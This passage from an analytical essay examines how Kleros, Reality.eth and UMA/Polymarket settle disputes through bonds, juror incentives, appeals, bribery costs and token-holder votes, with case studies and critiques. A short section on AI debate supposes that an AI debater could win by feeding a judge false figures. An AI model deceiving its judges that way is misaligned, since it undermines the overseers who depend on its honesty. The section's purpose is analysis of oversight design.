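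An administrator who can overrule the vote restores that authority, but users then have to trust the administrator. Buterin preferred a fork that users judge for themselves. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a large deposit, perhaps 50 times the voting reward, and force a split like Augur's. Users would then move to the version they believed. Knowing this, voters would have to satisfy people who could check the facts, and honest voting would become the only stable outcome.

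That conclusion holds only if users choose correctly, which requires them to know the answer or whom to trust, and to care enough to move. Programs that cannot read the news would follow whichever token had the higher price, which is reliable only while honest buyers have more money than the attacker. Buterin also thought users could judge very few disputes this way, so the vote would still settle most of them.

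### Guessing and judging

In *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Business Law Blog, the legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel object to the process as well as its results. They argue that rulings by Kleros and UMA do not count as arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under the New York Convention of 1958. An arbitrator looks for the answer that the facts and the applicable rules best support, and gives reasons for it, while a token voter tries to predict the majority, which is not judging even when the majority is right.

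That argument concerns what judging is, so it would stand even if the votes were always accurate. The essay also gives a reason to doubt their accuracy. Parties would usually settle if the right answer were obvious, so the disputes that reach a vote tend to have no obvious answer for voters to converge on. When voters do converge, it may be on a shared prejudice or misreading, which Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel call a "phony focal point".

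This second argument is weaker for prediction markets than for contracts. A trader with a large position may contest a clear answer in the hope of a lucky ruling, and many of UMA's "too early" disputes could probably be settled by reading a date. The essay's claim that voters do not deliberate also needs qualifying, because according to Sharma, Kleros jurors can publish their analyses and have debated cases in chat groups. Sharma complains that critics have not produced evidence of unjust rulings, although Kleros had by then settled 1,365 disputes. That total doesn't show how many were settled correctly, so neither side had the evidence it needed.

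### How far the worry carries over to debate

AI debate also rewards predicting a verdict, but the reward goes to the debaters. If a judge tends to trust exact figures, a debater can gain by supplying them, even false ones, unless its opponent can show the judge the error.

A Kleros juror who is sure the evidence supports "No" still has a financial reason to vote "Yes" if she expects the final majority to do so. A debate judge doesn't have to have such a reason, because the protocol doesn't require paying judges for agreeing with each other. The free bribe also fails without that reward. It is free only because jurors get the normal reward when the false side wins, so the attacker owes them nothing. A briber would have to pay a debate judge directly.

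A model trained to predict human verdicts is rewarded for matching someone else's verdict, but that person read the debate and gave an opinion rather than guessing what others would say. If developers instead trained several AI judges to agree with each other, with no outside labels, the beauty-contest critique would apply in full, because the judges could settle on a shared error as easily as on the truth.

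### What the critical view predicts

If the critics are right, false rulings should cluster where the evidence takes a lot of work to read, where the written rule differs from how most people understand the question, or where a large holder's preference is well known. Voters should still agree with each other in many of these cases, so a lopsided vote would be poor evidence of truth. Larger panels should often repeat the first panel's mistake, since their members would be drawn to the same misleading answer. On the optimistic view, appeals should correct such mistakes.

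Free bribes would be hard to detect from payments, because a successful one involves none. The offer is easier to detect, since voters have to hear about it and believe it.

Tan suggests an experiment to test the central claim. Two groups would judge the same case, but only one would see the feature that makes an unjust answer stand out. Paying some jurors a flat fee and others for matching the majority would then show how much of the error comes from the reward. If both sets of jurors made the same mistakes, the reward would not be the cause. The critics would also have trouble explaining it if voters repeatedly chose a true but unpopular answer when a large holder wanted the opposite.

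## Reality.eth and Kleros: doubling bonds backed by a jury

Reality.eth and Kleros are separate systems. Reality.eth collects the bonds and refers serious disputes to an outside arbitrator, often Kleros, which has its own jurors and appeals. A dispute that goes through both can escalate in two stages, first through rising bonds and then through larger juries.

### One dispute, four bonds

Someone posts a question on Reality.eth, sets a time limit and names an arbitrator. They can also offer a reward for the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a bridge opened before June, the true answer is "No", the limit is 24 hours and there is no reward.

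1. Ana answers "No" with a bond of $10, which starts the clock.
2. Ben answers "Yes" with $20, and the 24 hours start again.
3. Carla restores "No" with $40.
4. Ben restores "Yes" with $80.

"Yes" will now become final in 24 hours unless someone acts. Carla can post $160, pay the arbitrator for a ruling, or give up. Under the rules in Realitio's white paper, someone who repeats an earlier answer and wins must pay the earlier answerer an amount equal to that person's bond. This rewards people who find the truth early, even if someone richer has to defend it. The possible gains and losses are:

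| How the dispute ends | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla gives up and "Yes" becomes final | −$10 | +$50 | −$40 |
| Carla posts $160 and Ben gives up | +$10 | −$100 | +$90 |
| Carla pays the arbitrator, who rules "No" | +$10 | −$100 | +$90, minus the fee |
| Carla pays the arbitrator, who rules "Yes" | −$10 | +$50 | −$40, minus the fee |

Carla's $90 is the $100 from Ben's two bonds, less the $10 she owes Ana.

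Reality.eth's *Arbitrators*, a guide for prospective arbitrators, says that when a ruling changes the answer, the arbitrator must credit whoever paid for the ruling, so that this person collects even if someone else gave the right answer earlier. Otherwise a liar could post both the right answer and a false one under different names, and recover his bond when the false one lost.

Paying for a ruling makes sense only when more money is at stake than the arbitrator's fee. A win takes Carla from a loss of $40 to a gain of $90, so she would pay at most $130 for it, even if she was certain of winning. If the arbitrator charges $300, she has no financial reason to request a ruling yet. After one more exchange, with Carla at $160 and Ben at $320, a win would be worth $610 to her. Reality.eth expects most requests to come once the bonds exceed the fee, and tells arbitrators to charge enough to cover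 a thorough hearing.

### Why the arbitrator limits the system's honesty

If nobody pays for a ruling, the outcome depends only on who has more money and is paying attention. Suppose Ana and Carla have $1,000 between them and are disputing an answer with Ben. They post bonds of $10, $40, $160 and $640, a total of $850, and Ben doubles each one. His last bond is $1,280, and they cannot afford the $2,560 they need to answer it. Ben gets back the $1,700 he posted, along with their $850. According to Reality.eth's guide, the side with more tokens prevails when a question has no arbitrator.

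An arbitrator helps only if somebody notices the false answer before the time limit expires. Realitio's white paper warns that an attacker could hide false answers by flooding the system with other questions and answering those correctly, which costs little because the attacker collects the rewards. Arbitrators can discourage this by charging a fee for each question. The white paper also warns that when a question has many plausible answers, people may hesitate to correct an obvious error because the system might settle on a different correction from theirs.

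Whoever asks the question chooses the arbitrator, which can be a company, a token vote, a Kleros jury or a program the asker controls. If the arbitrator is corrupt, a liar who knows it will rule for him can safely post any bond, and he collects the bonds of everyone who posts the truth. The bonds therefore cannot make disputed answers more honest than the arbitrator is. This matters most when an answer controls a lot of money, as it does for some blockchain organisations that let Reality.eth answers release funds from their treasuries. Those treasuries at one point held more than $30 million in total.

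### How Kleros chooses and pays jurors

A small program connects the two systems. According to Kleros's documentation, the program sends the question to a particular court and requests a set number of votes, such as five. Kleros has a General Court, with specialised courts beneath it for subjects such as software or translation.

To serve as a juror in a Kleros court, a person deposits the project's token, PNK, and their chance of selection is proportional to the amount. The same person can be drawn more than once for a case and gets a vote each time. Lesaege and colleagues explain that this removes any advantage from splitting tokens among many accounts. However, people can still buy a better chance of sitting on a case. Someone with 20% of a court's tokens has about a 10% chance of holding most of the votes on a panel of three, 3% on a panel of seven and 0.4% on a panel of 15. For someone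 with 60% of the tokens, the chance rises from 65% on a panel of three to 79% on a panel of 15.

Jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy. Each then submits their vote in a coded form that others cannot read, and reveals it after the deadline. Courts that handle small disputes can let everyone see the votes from the start. Jurors who match the final ruling share the fees and the deposits lost by those who did not, which creates the risks for truthfulness described in the previous section. Paying a fixed fee instead would let jurors collect it by voting at random without studying the evidence, as Caragiannis and Schwartzbach point out.

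Lesaege and colleagues calculate how large the deposit must be to make careless voting unprofitable. Let f be the fee per juror, D the deposit at risk and M the number of jurors. A careful juror matches the final ruling with probability p, and a juror who doesn't read the evidence matches it with probability t. If all the others are careful, the careless juror's average return is

(t/p) × (f + D) × (1 − (1 − p)^M) − D.

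With three jurors, a $20 fee, p = 90% and t = 70%, careless voting is profitable until the deposit reaches about $70. A careful juror earns close to the full $20 on average, minus the value of her time. A court needs a larger deposit when one side wins most of its cases, because a juror who always votes for that side will usually be right.

### Four appeals and who pays for them

Each appeal goes to a panel of twice the previous size plus one. If every juror costs $20, the numbers are:

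| | Jurors | Cost of this panel | Total cost so far | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing | 3 | $60 | $60 | 2 |
| First appeal | 7 | $140 | $200 | 4 |
| Second appeal | 15 | $300 | $500 | 8 |
| Third appeal | 31 | $620 | $1,120 | 16 |
| Fourth appeal | 63 | $1,260 | $2,380 | 32 |

The fee can change during a case, because the case moves up to a broader court once its panel exceeds a certain size.

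Kleros has funded appeals in more than one way. In the simplest, whoever appeals pays and does not get the money back, so appealing a small case is rarely worthwhile. Another method requires both sides to deposit the jurors' fees plus an extra stake. The loser's fees go to the jurors, and its extra stake goes to the winner. If only one side pays, it wins without another hearing, even if the jury has just ruled against it. Someone with a correct ruling could therefore lose for lack of money, so Kleros lets outsiders fund either side in return for a share of the extra stake.

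Whether outsiders will do this depends on the odds. In the first appeal, with $140 in fees, the extra stake might be $70 for the side that won the first hearing and $140 for the side that lost. People who back the earlier loser would then gain $70 if they are right and lose $280 if they are wrong, so they need to be more than 80% sure of a reversal. People who back the earlier winner would gain $140 or lose $210, so they need to be more than 60% sure that the ruling will stand. An outsider who thinks a ruling has a 70% chance of being overturned would therefore not back the earlier loser.

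Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that funders as a group lose money on every appeal because their money pays the jurors, so both sides attract outside funding only when people hold very different views of the case. Outside funding should therefore work best against obvious errors. Correcting a doubtful ruling usually depends on a party with enough at stake to pay for the appeal.

### Case counts and contested rulings

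Kleros is the busiest court of this kind. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, while Aragon Court, a similar rival, had settled fewer than 50. On an undated page, Kleros reports a total of more than 2,500.

Kleros's *Project Update 2026* reports that its Curation Court, which decides whether entries belong on public lists, had handled 508 disputes, 235 of them in 2025. Kleros counts more than 16,000 submissions to its lists, so people challenged about three in every 100 if the two totals cover the same lists and period. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, had sent Kleros nearly 120 customer complaints. Local authorities in Argentina had also tried Kleros, with three official cases in Lavalle and nearly 15 in Junín.

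These totals do not include an appeal rate or a reversal rate. Kleros also reports that organisations honoured 100% of its rulings and that nobody escalated a case to a court or regulator. Those figures measure compliance and don't show that the rulings were correct, because a company would also honour a ruling that wrongly favoured it.

Kleros's list of famous cases includes two from Omen, a prediction market that used Reality.eth with Kleros as arbitrator. Case 302 concerned a market on the number of COVID deaths in the United States, and case 532 concerned a market on whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 US presidential election. Someone challenged the answer to the election market in December 2020, and one side argued that the final result could not yet be known. The jurors ruled "Yes", which settled more than $2.5 million in payouts. Judging whether they were correct requires checking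 the market's rules as they stood that December. Biden's later taking office does not settle the question, because the objection was that "Yes" came too early.

The published accounts of both systems report no false answer that became final because nobody challenged it. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since an unchallenged false answer produces no dispute to count. Someone would have to check the final answers against the evidence to find one.

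### What the Doges on Trial votes show

The fullest public analysis of Kleros votes covers Doges on Trial, Kleros's 2018 pilot with doge images. Kleros examined disputes numbered up to 148. In cases without an ongoing bribery attack, jurors split 2–1 in 16 first hearings and split in 10 second-round hearings. So people appealed at least 10 of roughly 150 disputes, or about 7%. The rate must be higher if any appeal panels were unanimous. Kleros does not report how many appeals changed the result.

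A lazy juror who always voted "not doge" would have had a net loss of about 49 deposits, because most cases were unanimous and left no losing deposits to collect. In a 2–1 win, she and the two other winners would have shared one deposit, but each time she was on the losing side she would have lost a whole one. Always voting "doge" would have led to a net loss of about 78. When Kleros gave more weight to cases with more votes, the losses rose to 101 deposits for "not doge" and 645 for "doge".

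In his reply to Tan, Sharma uses this kind of result to argue that lazy voting loses on average, but the calculation leaves out fees. A lazy juror collects a fee in every unanimous case that matches her vote, so she could have made a net profit if fees were large enough compared with deposits.

Kleros's test for copying found 11 late losing votes, where random timing would produce about 13. If nobody was copying, chance alone would produce 11 or fewer about 32% of the time (p = 0.316). A sample this small could easily miss a moderate amount of copying.

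The clearest statistical result is that, on images showing both a dog and a cat, jurors became less willing to vote "doge" as time passed (72 votes, p = 0.0013). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because votes on the same image are not independent and some jurors may have voted on several images.

Jurors seem to have paid some attention to evidence. They were more divided over a captioned portrait of Paolo Lucio Anafesto, supposedly the first doge of Venice, than over a similar one of Leonardo Loredan. Kleros suggests that the words "Believed to be" in Anafesto's caption put some jurors off, because historians are not sure he existed.

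These analyses compare jurors' votes with each other, so they don't measure accuracy. People outside the court could label most of the images in an afternoon, so the pilot would be one of the easiest parts of Kleros's record to check.

### The missing error rate

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that no empirical study of Kleros's error rate existed, so whether its jurors converge on the truth "remains conjecture". No such study seems to have appeared since. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) discusses several possible causes of error, including that wealthier token holders often dominate the juror pools and that some jurors treat the work as a way to earn a return on their tokens. It does not estimate how many rulings are wrong.

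In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros describe the closest thing to a test, in which AI models ruled on 99 Lemon complaints that human jurors had already decided. The models received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human total. Claude Opus 4.8 ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, ten of them in the company's favour, so the customer won five in total.

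One case involved a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had no authentication record linking the payment to the customer. Given the same evidence, the older Claude model treated the missing record as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer, while the newer one ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

The experiment therefore shows that the choice of model affects who wins, but it does not show whether the human jurors were right. If ChatGPT was correct, the jurors were too generous to customers, but if Claude Opus 4.7 was correct, ChatGPT was too harsh. Similar totals would not show whether the jurors were right either, because two judges can each find for 14 customers and choose different ones.

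Without independent labels of the right answers, nobody can say how often Kleros or Reality.eth is right, whether appeals correct more errors than they create, or whether unchallenged answers are more reliable than disputed ones. Even a published reversal rate would not be enough, because if larger panels overturned 20% of first rulings, those reversals could reflect mistakes by either the first panels or the larger ones.

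Work on the Chinese shopping site Taobao has shown that researchers can measure bias without knowing the right answers. Taobao has used volunteer juries of buyers and sellers to settle disputes between customers and shops. Jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The gap was larger in close cases and when jurors felt their own group's interests were threatened. It was 95% smaller among jurors with a typical amount of experience than among new jurors.

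A similar study of Kleros could compare how large and small token holders, or new and experienced jurors, vote on the same cases. Taobao's jurors were volunteers, so Kleros jurors, who lose money for disagreeing with the majority, may be more or less biased. The penalty might discourage a juror from favouring her own side, or it might make everyone follow the bias of the largest group.

### Does a larger jury know more?

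Appeals in Kleros bring in more jurors. Whether this makes a ruling more accurate depends on the jurors and on how they make mistakes. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, uses a classic result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of N jurors is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, the chance of a correct majority is

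P = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where the sum runs over every k above N/2, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from N. When p is above one half, a larger panel is more accurate. When p is below one half, it is less accurate.

The table gives the results for three kinds of juror. Each juror in the last row has a 70% chance of being right in four-fifths of cases and a 20% chance in the rest, where the evidence misleads most people.

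| Chance that each juror is right | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in every case | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| 40% in every case | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 70% in most cases, 20% in misleading ones | 65% | 71% | 76% | 79% |

Jurors in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate on average, at 60%. A large enough panel would almost always be right if jurors' mistakes were independent, but with shared mistakes no panel can be right more than 80% of the time, because adding jurors makes it more certain to get the misleading cases wrong. Schuh's sources of shared error include common misinformation, evidence that one party has shaped, and the habits of a profession. Rewarding jurors for agreement gives them another reason to make the same mistake.

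Sharma cites research in which crowds were more accurate than experts, but a crowd's accuracy depends on its members making different mistakes. Lesaege and colleagues claim only that larger panels are more representative of the juror community. Being representative helps if most of the community would judge the case correctly.

Ast, George and Dean recommend panels of AI models for the same reason, to average out individual leanings. But all three models they tested favoured the company, and a majority vote would have kept that tendency, whether or not it was justified. The vote would have found for the customer in between four and seven of the 99 cases.

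The case for larger panels is stronger as a defence against bribery, although the cost of bribing them depends on how much jurors have at stake. With a $20 fee and a $70 deposit, a juror who takes a bribe and ends up on the losing side loses about $90. Compensating a majority on each of the five panels in the earlier example would mean paying for 62 votes, or about $5,600. That cost would protect a dispute over a few hundred dollars, but not one the size of the Biden market unless the deposits were far higher, jurors refused the money or the attacker could not find them in time. Schuh recommends using a court only for disputes worth less than the cheapest attack on it, whether by bribing jurors or by buying enough tokens to control the panel.

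In its instructions, Kleros also treats appeals largely as a defence against attacks. A case that moves up from a specialised court reaches jurors who may know less about the subject. Under the General Court's policy, these jurors should look for signs of bribery or other manipulation, and uphold the earlier ruling if they find none and lack the skills to judge the case themselves. For example, if jurors in a translation court made an honest mistake about a Korean text, a larger panel that could not read Korean would be expected to leave the mistake in place.

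An appeal would bring in more knowledge only if it had better evidence or jurors who understood the subject better. Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors* notes that courts like Kleros do not formally check credentials and instead rely on financial incentives to attract suitable jurors. Schuh's design lets a court require a credential, such as a dentist's licence, before someone can join the pool. Kleros is studying digital credentials for the same purpose. Such checks could make each juror more accurate, but the court would then depend on whoever issues the credentials, and jurors with the same training might still make the same mistakes.

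## UMA: unchallenged answers and votes by token holders

UMA puts unsettled disputes to a vote open to all its token holders, whereas Kleros draws a jury. Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022, and UMA disputes have since involved far larger sums than the typical Kleros case. Researchers can use these disputes to check separately for the two ways a bonded system can fail: nobody challenges a false answer, or somebody does and the tribunal still rules wrongly.

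### From proposal to vote

Suppose Polymarket traders are betting on whether a parliament will pass a budget by 30 June. The budget passes on 12 June, and someone proposes the answer "Yes". According to Polymarket's *Resolution* guide, the proposer typically posts a $750 bond, and anyone can dispute the answer within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, "Yes" shares pay out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. The reward is $2, according to *UMA Oracle* in the independent handbook PolymarketGuide.

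If someone disputes the first proposed answer, a second proposal replaces it. The market's outcome depends on a vote only if someone disputes the second proposal too. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a review of the software that connects UMA to Polymarket, explains that token holders still rule on the first proposal, but their ruling affects only the bonds, not the market's outcome.

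Before a vote, people spend a day or two arguing about the evidence on the chat service Discord. Voters then have 24 hours to submit coded ballots and another 24 to reveal them. They can answer "Yes", "No", "unknown" or "too early". Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it and at least 5 million tokens take part. If either condition fails, the vote moves to the next round, and voters can delete the question after four failed rounds. Anyone who backs a losing answer or misses the vote forfeits 0.1% of their stake to the winners.

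A disputer who wins the vote gains half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and one who loses forfeits $750. Disputing therefore pays on average only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds, before counting the cost of gathering evidence. Proposers need to be right even more often, because losing one dispute in every 300 proposals would wipe out their $2 rewards. Many probably have another motive, such as getting paid sooner for winning shares they hold.

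### How many answers people dispute

Published dispute rates run from about 0.2% to 2%, partly because people count different things. In Nechepurenko's count of Polymarket proposals, mentioned earlier, 1% were disputed. Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* reports that UMA had resolved more than 55,000 questions of all kinds, 98% of them without a dispute. Polymarket told the reporter Nick Devor that 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote over the previous 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

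That last figure probably understates how often people dispute the answers UMA handles. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports that nearly 2,000 contracts were disputed and settled through UMA in about the same year. If both figures are right, Polymarket's total was roughly 950,000 markets. Yet ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts only 435,672 markets settled in the five years to mid-March 2026. Polymarket may have included in its total short-term price markets, which a data feed settles automatically and nobody can dispute.

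The number of disputes has risen quickly. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed markets between January and mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, over three times as many as a year earlier. Trading also grew, so these counts alone don't show that answers became worse.

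Disputes are concentrated in large markets. According to Outlook Money, about 230 disputed contracts that settled in April 2026 had more than $1 billion in combined trading, an average of over $4 million. ACDC's totals average about $125,000 per market. The periods differ, but the gap is so wide that the share of money in disputed markets must be much higher than the share of markets that are disputed.

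A low dispute rate could also reflect a lack of checking, because checking loses money when false answers are rare. Liu and colleagues assume that five minutes of human checking costs $1. At that price, someone who checks answers only to win the $375 needs one answer in 375 to be false to break even, even if nobody else disputes it first and the voters never err. Liu and colleagues put the cost of an AI check at about 20 cents, which lowers the break-even point to one in 1,875.

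Traders have a stronger reason to check. Someone with $5,000 of shares that should pay out will probably notice a false proposal within two hours, and will complain loudly if it goes through. Large errors are therefore unlikely to go unnoticed. Errors in small markets are more likely to be missed, because the traders have little to lose and checkers have no particular reason to look.

None of these dispute counts comes from checking unchallenged answers against the rules and evidence, so they don't show how high the error rate could be. At $4 per check, auditing 1,000 randomly chosen unchallenged answers would cost only $4,000. If reviewers found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of unchallenged answers were false. The audit should sample large markets separately, since a simple random sample would contain mostly small ones.

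### What disputes usually correct

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at Yale and Duke, took their 3,323 votes from UMA's records up to June 2026. The full results were:

| Ruling | Votes | Share | What it means for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 54% | It stays open for a later proposal |
| Yes | 823 | 25% | "Yes" shares pay $1 |
| No | 640 | 19% | "No" shares pay $1 |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% | Every share pays 50 cents |

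Disputes most often correct the timing of an answer. UMA's *FAQs* give the example of someone who proposes the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends. Even if the Eagles go on to win, the proposal was wrong when it was made. Stopping it is useful because the other team might still have won after the market had paid out. But voters only need to check the rules and the time of the proposal to see the mistake.

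The 1,463 "Yes" and "No" rulings are a better test of whether voters can settle a contested fact. Liu and colleagues do not say how many were correct. They also report the rulings without the original proposals, so a "Yes" could mean that voters upheld a true answer or overturned a "No".

The figures suggest that disputing can be profitable. The disputer always wins when the ruling is "too early". If every dispute had used today's bonds, disputers would have broken even by winning the 1,792 "too early" votes and a little over a quarter of the rest. This supports the designers' claim that bonds attract people to correct mistakes, at least when the mistake is easy to prove.

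### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known failure was in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a mineral deal by the end of March 2025. Late that month, someone proposed "Yes" although there was no qualifying agreement, a mistake that was easy to spot. Someone else disputed the proposal, and the question went to a vote.

The correct ruling was "too early", because the deadline had not passed. But the voters ruled "Yes", so holders of "No" shares received nothing. The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the market's deadline.

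One token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented "governance attack", according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite, but it did not refund the traders who lost.

A quarter of the votes could not have decided the question alone. Other voters would have had to supply at least another quarter under a simple majority rule, or at least another 40% under the 65% rule. Rahman and colleagues suggest that some voters were afraid to oppose a large holder. A voter who expected "Yes" to win could avoid the 0.1% penalty by voting "Yes", and one who also held "Yes" shares stood to gain much more. Others may have misread the evidence. The vote totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and Liu and colleagues do not trace the large holder's bets, so the case shows that the ruling was false but not who planned it or profited from it.

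The deterrence argument depends on someone noticing a false answer and paying to oppose it. Someone did so here, on a question that required little expertise, and the tribunal still got it wrong, so a bigger reward for challengers would not have helped.

### Voters with bets of their own

According to Coinlive's summary of the Bloomberg analysis, more than 6,400 addresses voted on Polymarket disputes over three years, but nine of them had nearly half of the votes and were on the winning side almost every time. The nine may be good judges, or they may win because their own votes nearly decide the result.

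Many voters also bet on Polymarket. In her account of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports three findings:

- At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the outcome.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

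Devor found conflicts far more often. In a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period, 36 involved voters with active bets on the question, and in all 36 their votes matched their bets. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because 36 out of 50 implies a true rate between about 58% and 83%. The two investigations may have covered different periods or used different methods to link wallets to bets.

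Voting in line with a bet does not prove dishonesty, since a person who sincerely believes the answer is "No" will both bet and vote "No". A better test would be how people voted when clear evidence contradicted their bets. Neither account reports this.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Polymarket replied that voters must stake tokens and pay a penalty for incorrect votes, and that this discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But the penalty is small. A voter with $100,000 staked loses $100 by backing the losing answer, which is about the profit on 200 winning shares bought at 50 cents. If enough others vote the same way, the false answer wins and the honest voters pay the penalty instead.

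Lambur's reply also leaves out the influence a large voter can have before the count. In March 2026, traders had about $12 million in a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, the market's probability of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5%. Devor found no fresh news to explain the rise. It seems to have followed a Discord message in which a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "Yes" vote. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus among credible reports that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched, and "No" won.

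Whether "No" was correct depends on how the market's rule treats an unconfirmed statement. But the episode fits the critics' prediction that people watch each other as well as the evidence. Traders reacted to one voter's intentions, and voters reacted to Polymarket, the company that ran the market. Voters may have been reasonable to follow Polymarket's clarification, since the company wrote the rule.

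UMA hides ballots to prevent this kind of copying, but voters can still announce their choices. Other voters have time to respond because they can change their ballots as often as they like on the first day, according to PolymarketGuide's *Voting*. Voters reveal their choices on the second day, so the argument repeated by Asianet Newsable, that hidden ballots make bribery impossible to verify, holds only until then. The revealed votes are public, which allowed the reporters to match votes to bets, and a briber could use the same records to check who had cooperated.

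Small holders have little reason to check answers independently. A staker who missed all 354 Polymarket votes in March 2026 would have lost about 30% of their stake to penalties of 0.1% per vote, or about $300 on a $1,000 stake. Studying every question at $1 each would have cost $354. It was cheapest to vote with the apparent majority and study almost nothing.

UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and defended the practice by telling the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This defense has some force, because the people who know a market's rules best are often those who trade it. But their knowledge is a reason to let them submit evidence, and has little bearing on whether they should also decide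 the case. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming.

### The cost of controlling a vote

UMA's main defence is that a corrupt ruling would destroy the value of the voters' own tokens. Voters cannot withdraw their stake for a week, and UMA expects the price to fall sharply before they can sell. According to its FAQs, an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens. According to Devor, the token traded at about 51 cents in May 2026 and the whole supply was worth roughly $46 million. Buying 65% would therefore have cost about $30 million, plus whatever the buying added to the price.

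The voting rule, however, requires 65% of the staked tokens, and many holders do not stake. An attacker who buys tokens from existing voters needs only 65% of the current stake. Staking additional tokens enlarges the total, so an attacker who does this needs nearly twice as much as everyone else has staked.

Liu and colleagues compared this cost with the possible gain in 3,029 disputed markets. They measured the cost by the stake needed to control the vote, and the gain by open interest, the total value of positions still open when the dispute began. The gain exceeded the cost in 24 markets (0.8%). For example, if voters had staked $10 million in total, control would require $6.5 million, so a market with $8 million in open positions would be worth attacking by this measure.

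Open interest overstates what most attackers could win, because winning that much would require buying all the shares on the false side for almost nothing. But the calculation also makes attacks look harder than they are in two ways. First, an attacker keeps the tokens after a successful vote and loses only any fall in their value. Second, Liu and colleagues consider one market at a time, while UMA's standard compares the cost of control with everything an attacker could extract from all contracts together. Some voting rounds have dozens of disputes, so the total an attacker could extract might exceed the cost of control even if the amount from any single market would not.

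The minerals market also gives reason to doubt such formulas, which assume that an attacker must buy enough votes to win. A holder with a quarter of the votes was on the winning side there because others voted the same way.

### Approved proposers and trusted resolvers

UMA has made votes harder to capture by raising the winning threshold from a simple majority to 65%. The higher threshold also makes rulings easier to block, because a group with just over 35% of the staked tokens can now prevent any answer from winning. The nine large wallets in the Bloomberg analysis had more than that. Blocking a true answer doesn't make the market pay out on a false one, but it holds up everyone's money and may give Polymarket a reason to step in.

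A second reform restricts who can propose answers. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that UMA's token holders approved it in August 2025. The first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Anyone could still dispute an answer. The main aim was to stop inexperienced people from proposing too early and delaying markets by up to four days. Critics argued that the list concentrates power and that clearer market rules would prevent more disputes.

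An approved proposer would probably not have submitted the false "Yes" on the minerals deal. The reform gives less protection against someone who disputes a true answer twice to force a vote and then captures the vote. Its effect on proposals made too early is unclear. According to Outlook Money, the number of disputed contracts settled in a month rose from 79 in about October 2025 to 230 in April 2026, but the number of markets also grew. Comparing the share of "too early" rulings before and after August 2025 would be more informative, and UMA's public records should make that possible.

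The third reform moves some control from token holders to named operators. In the system that OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026, an unchallenged answer becomes final only when a trusted resolver settles it, even if the time limit has passed. Managers can change the bond, the time limit and the list of proposers for a single question, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can set a market's result directly. OpenZeppelin assumes that they are all honest. It also notes that the software does not limit how long a market can remain unresolved.

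A resolver could catch false answers that nobody challenged, although the audit does not say whether resolvers read the evidence or simply confirm what they receive. The power to set results is a bigger change. According to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA*, a UMA ruling was previously final on the blockchain, and Polymarket could only refund the losers. Devor reports one case in which Polymarket declared UMA's answer wrong and then refunded the losers. PolymarketGuide adds that such interventions became rarer as Polymarket began to issue clarifications earlier, and that voters usually treat these clarifications as authoritative.

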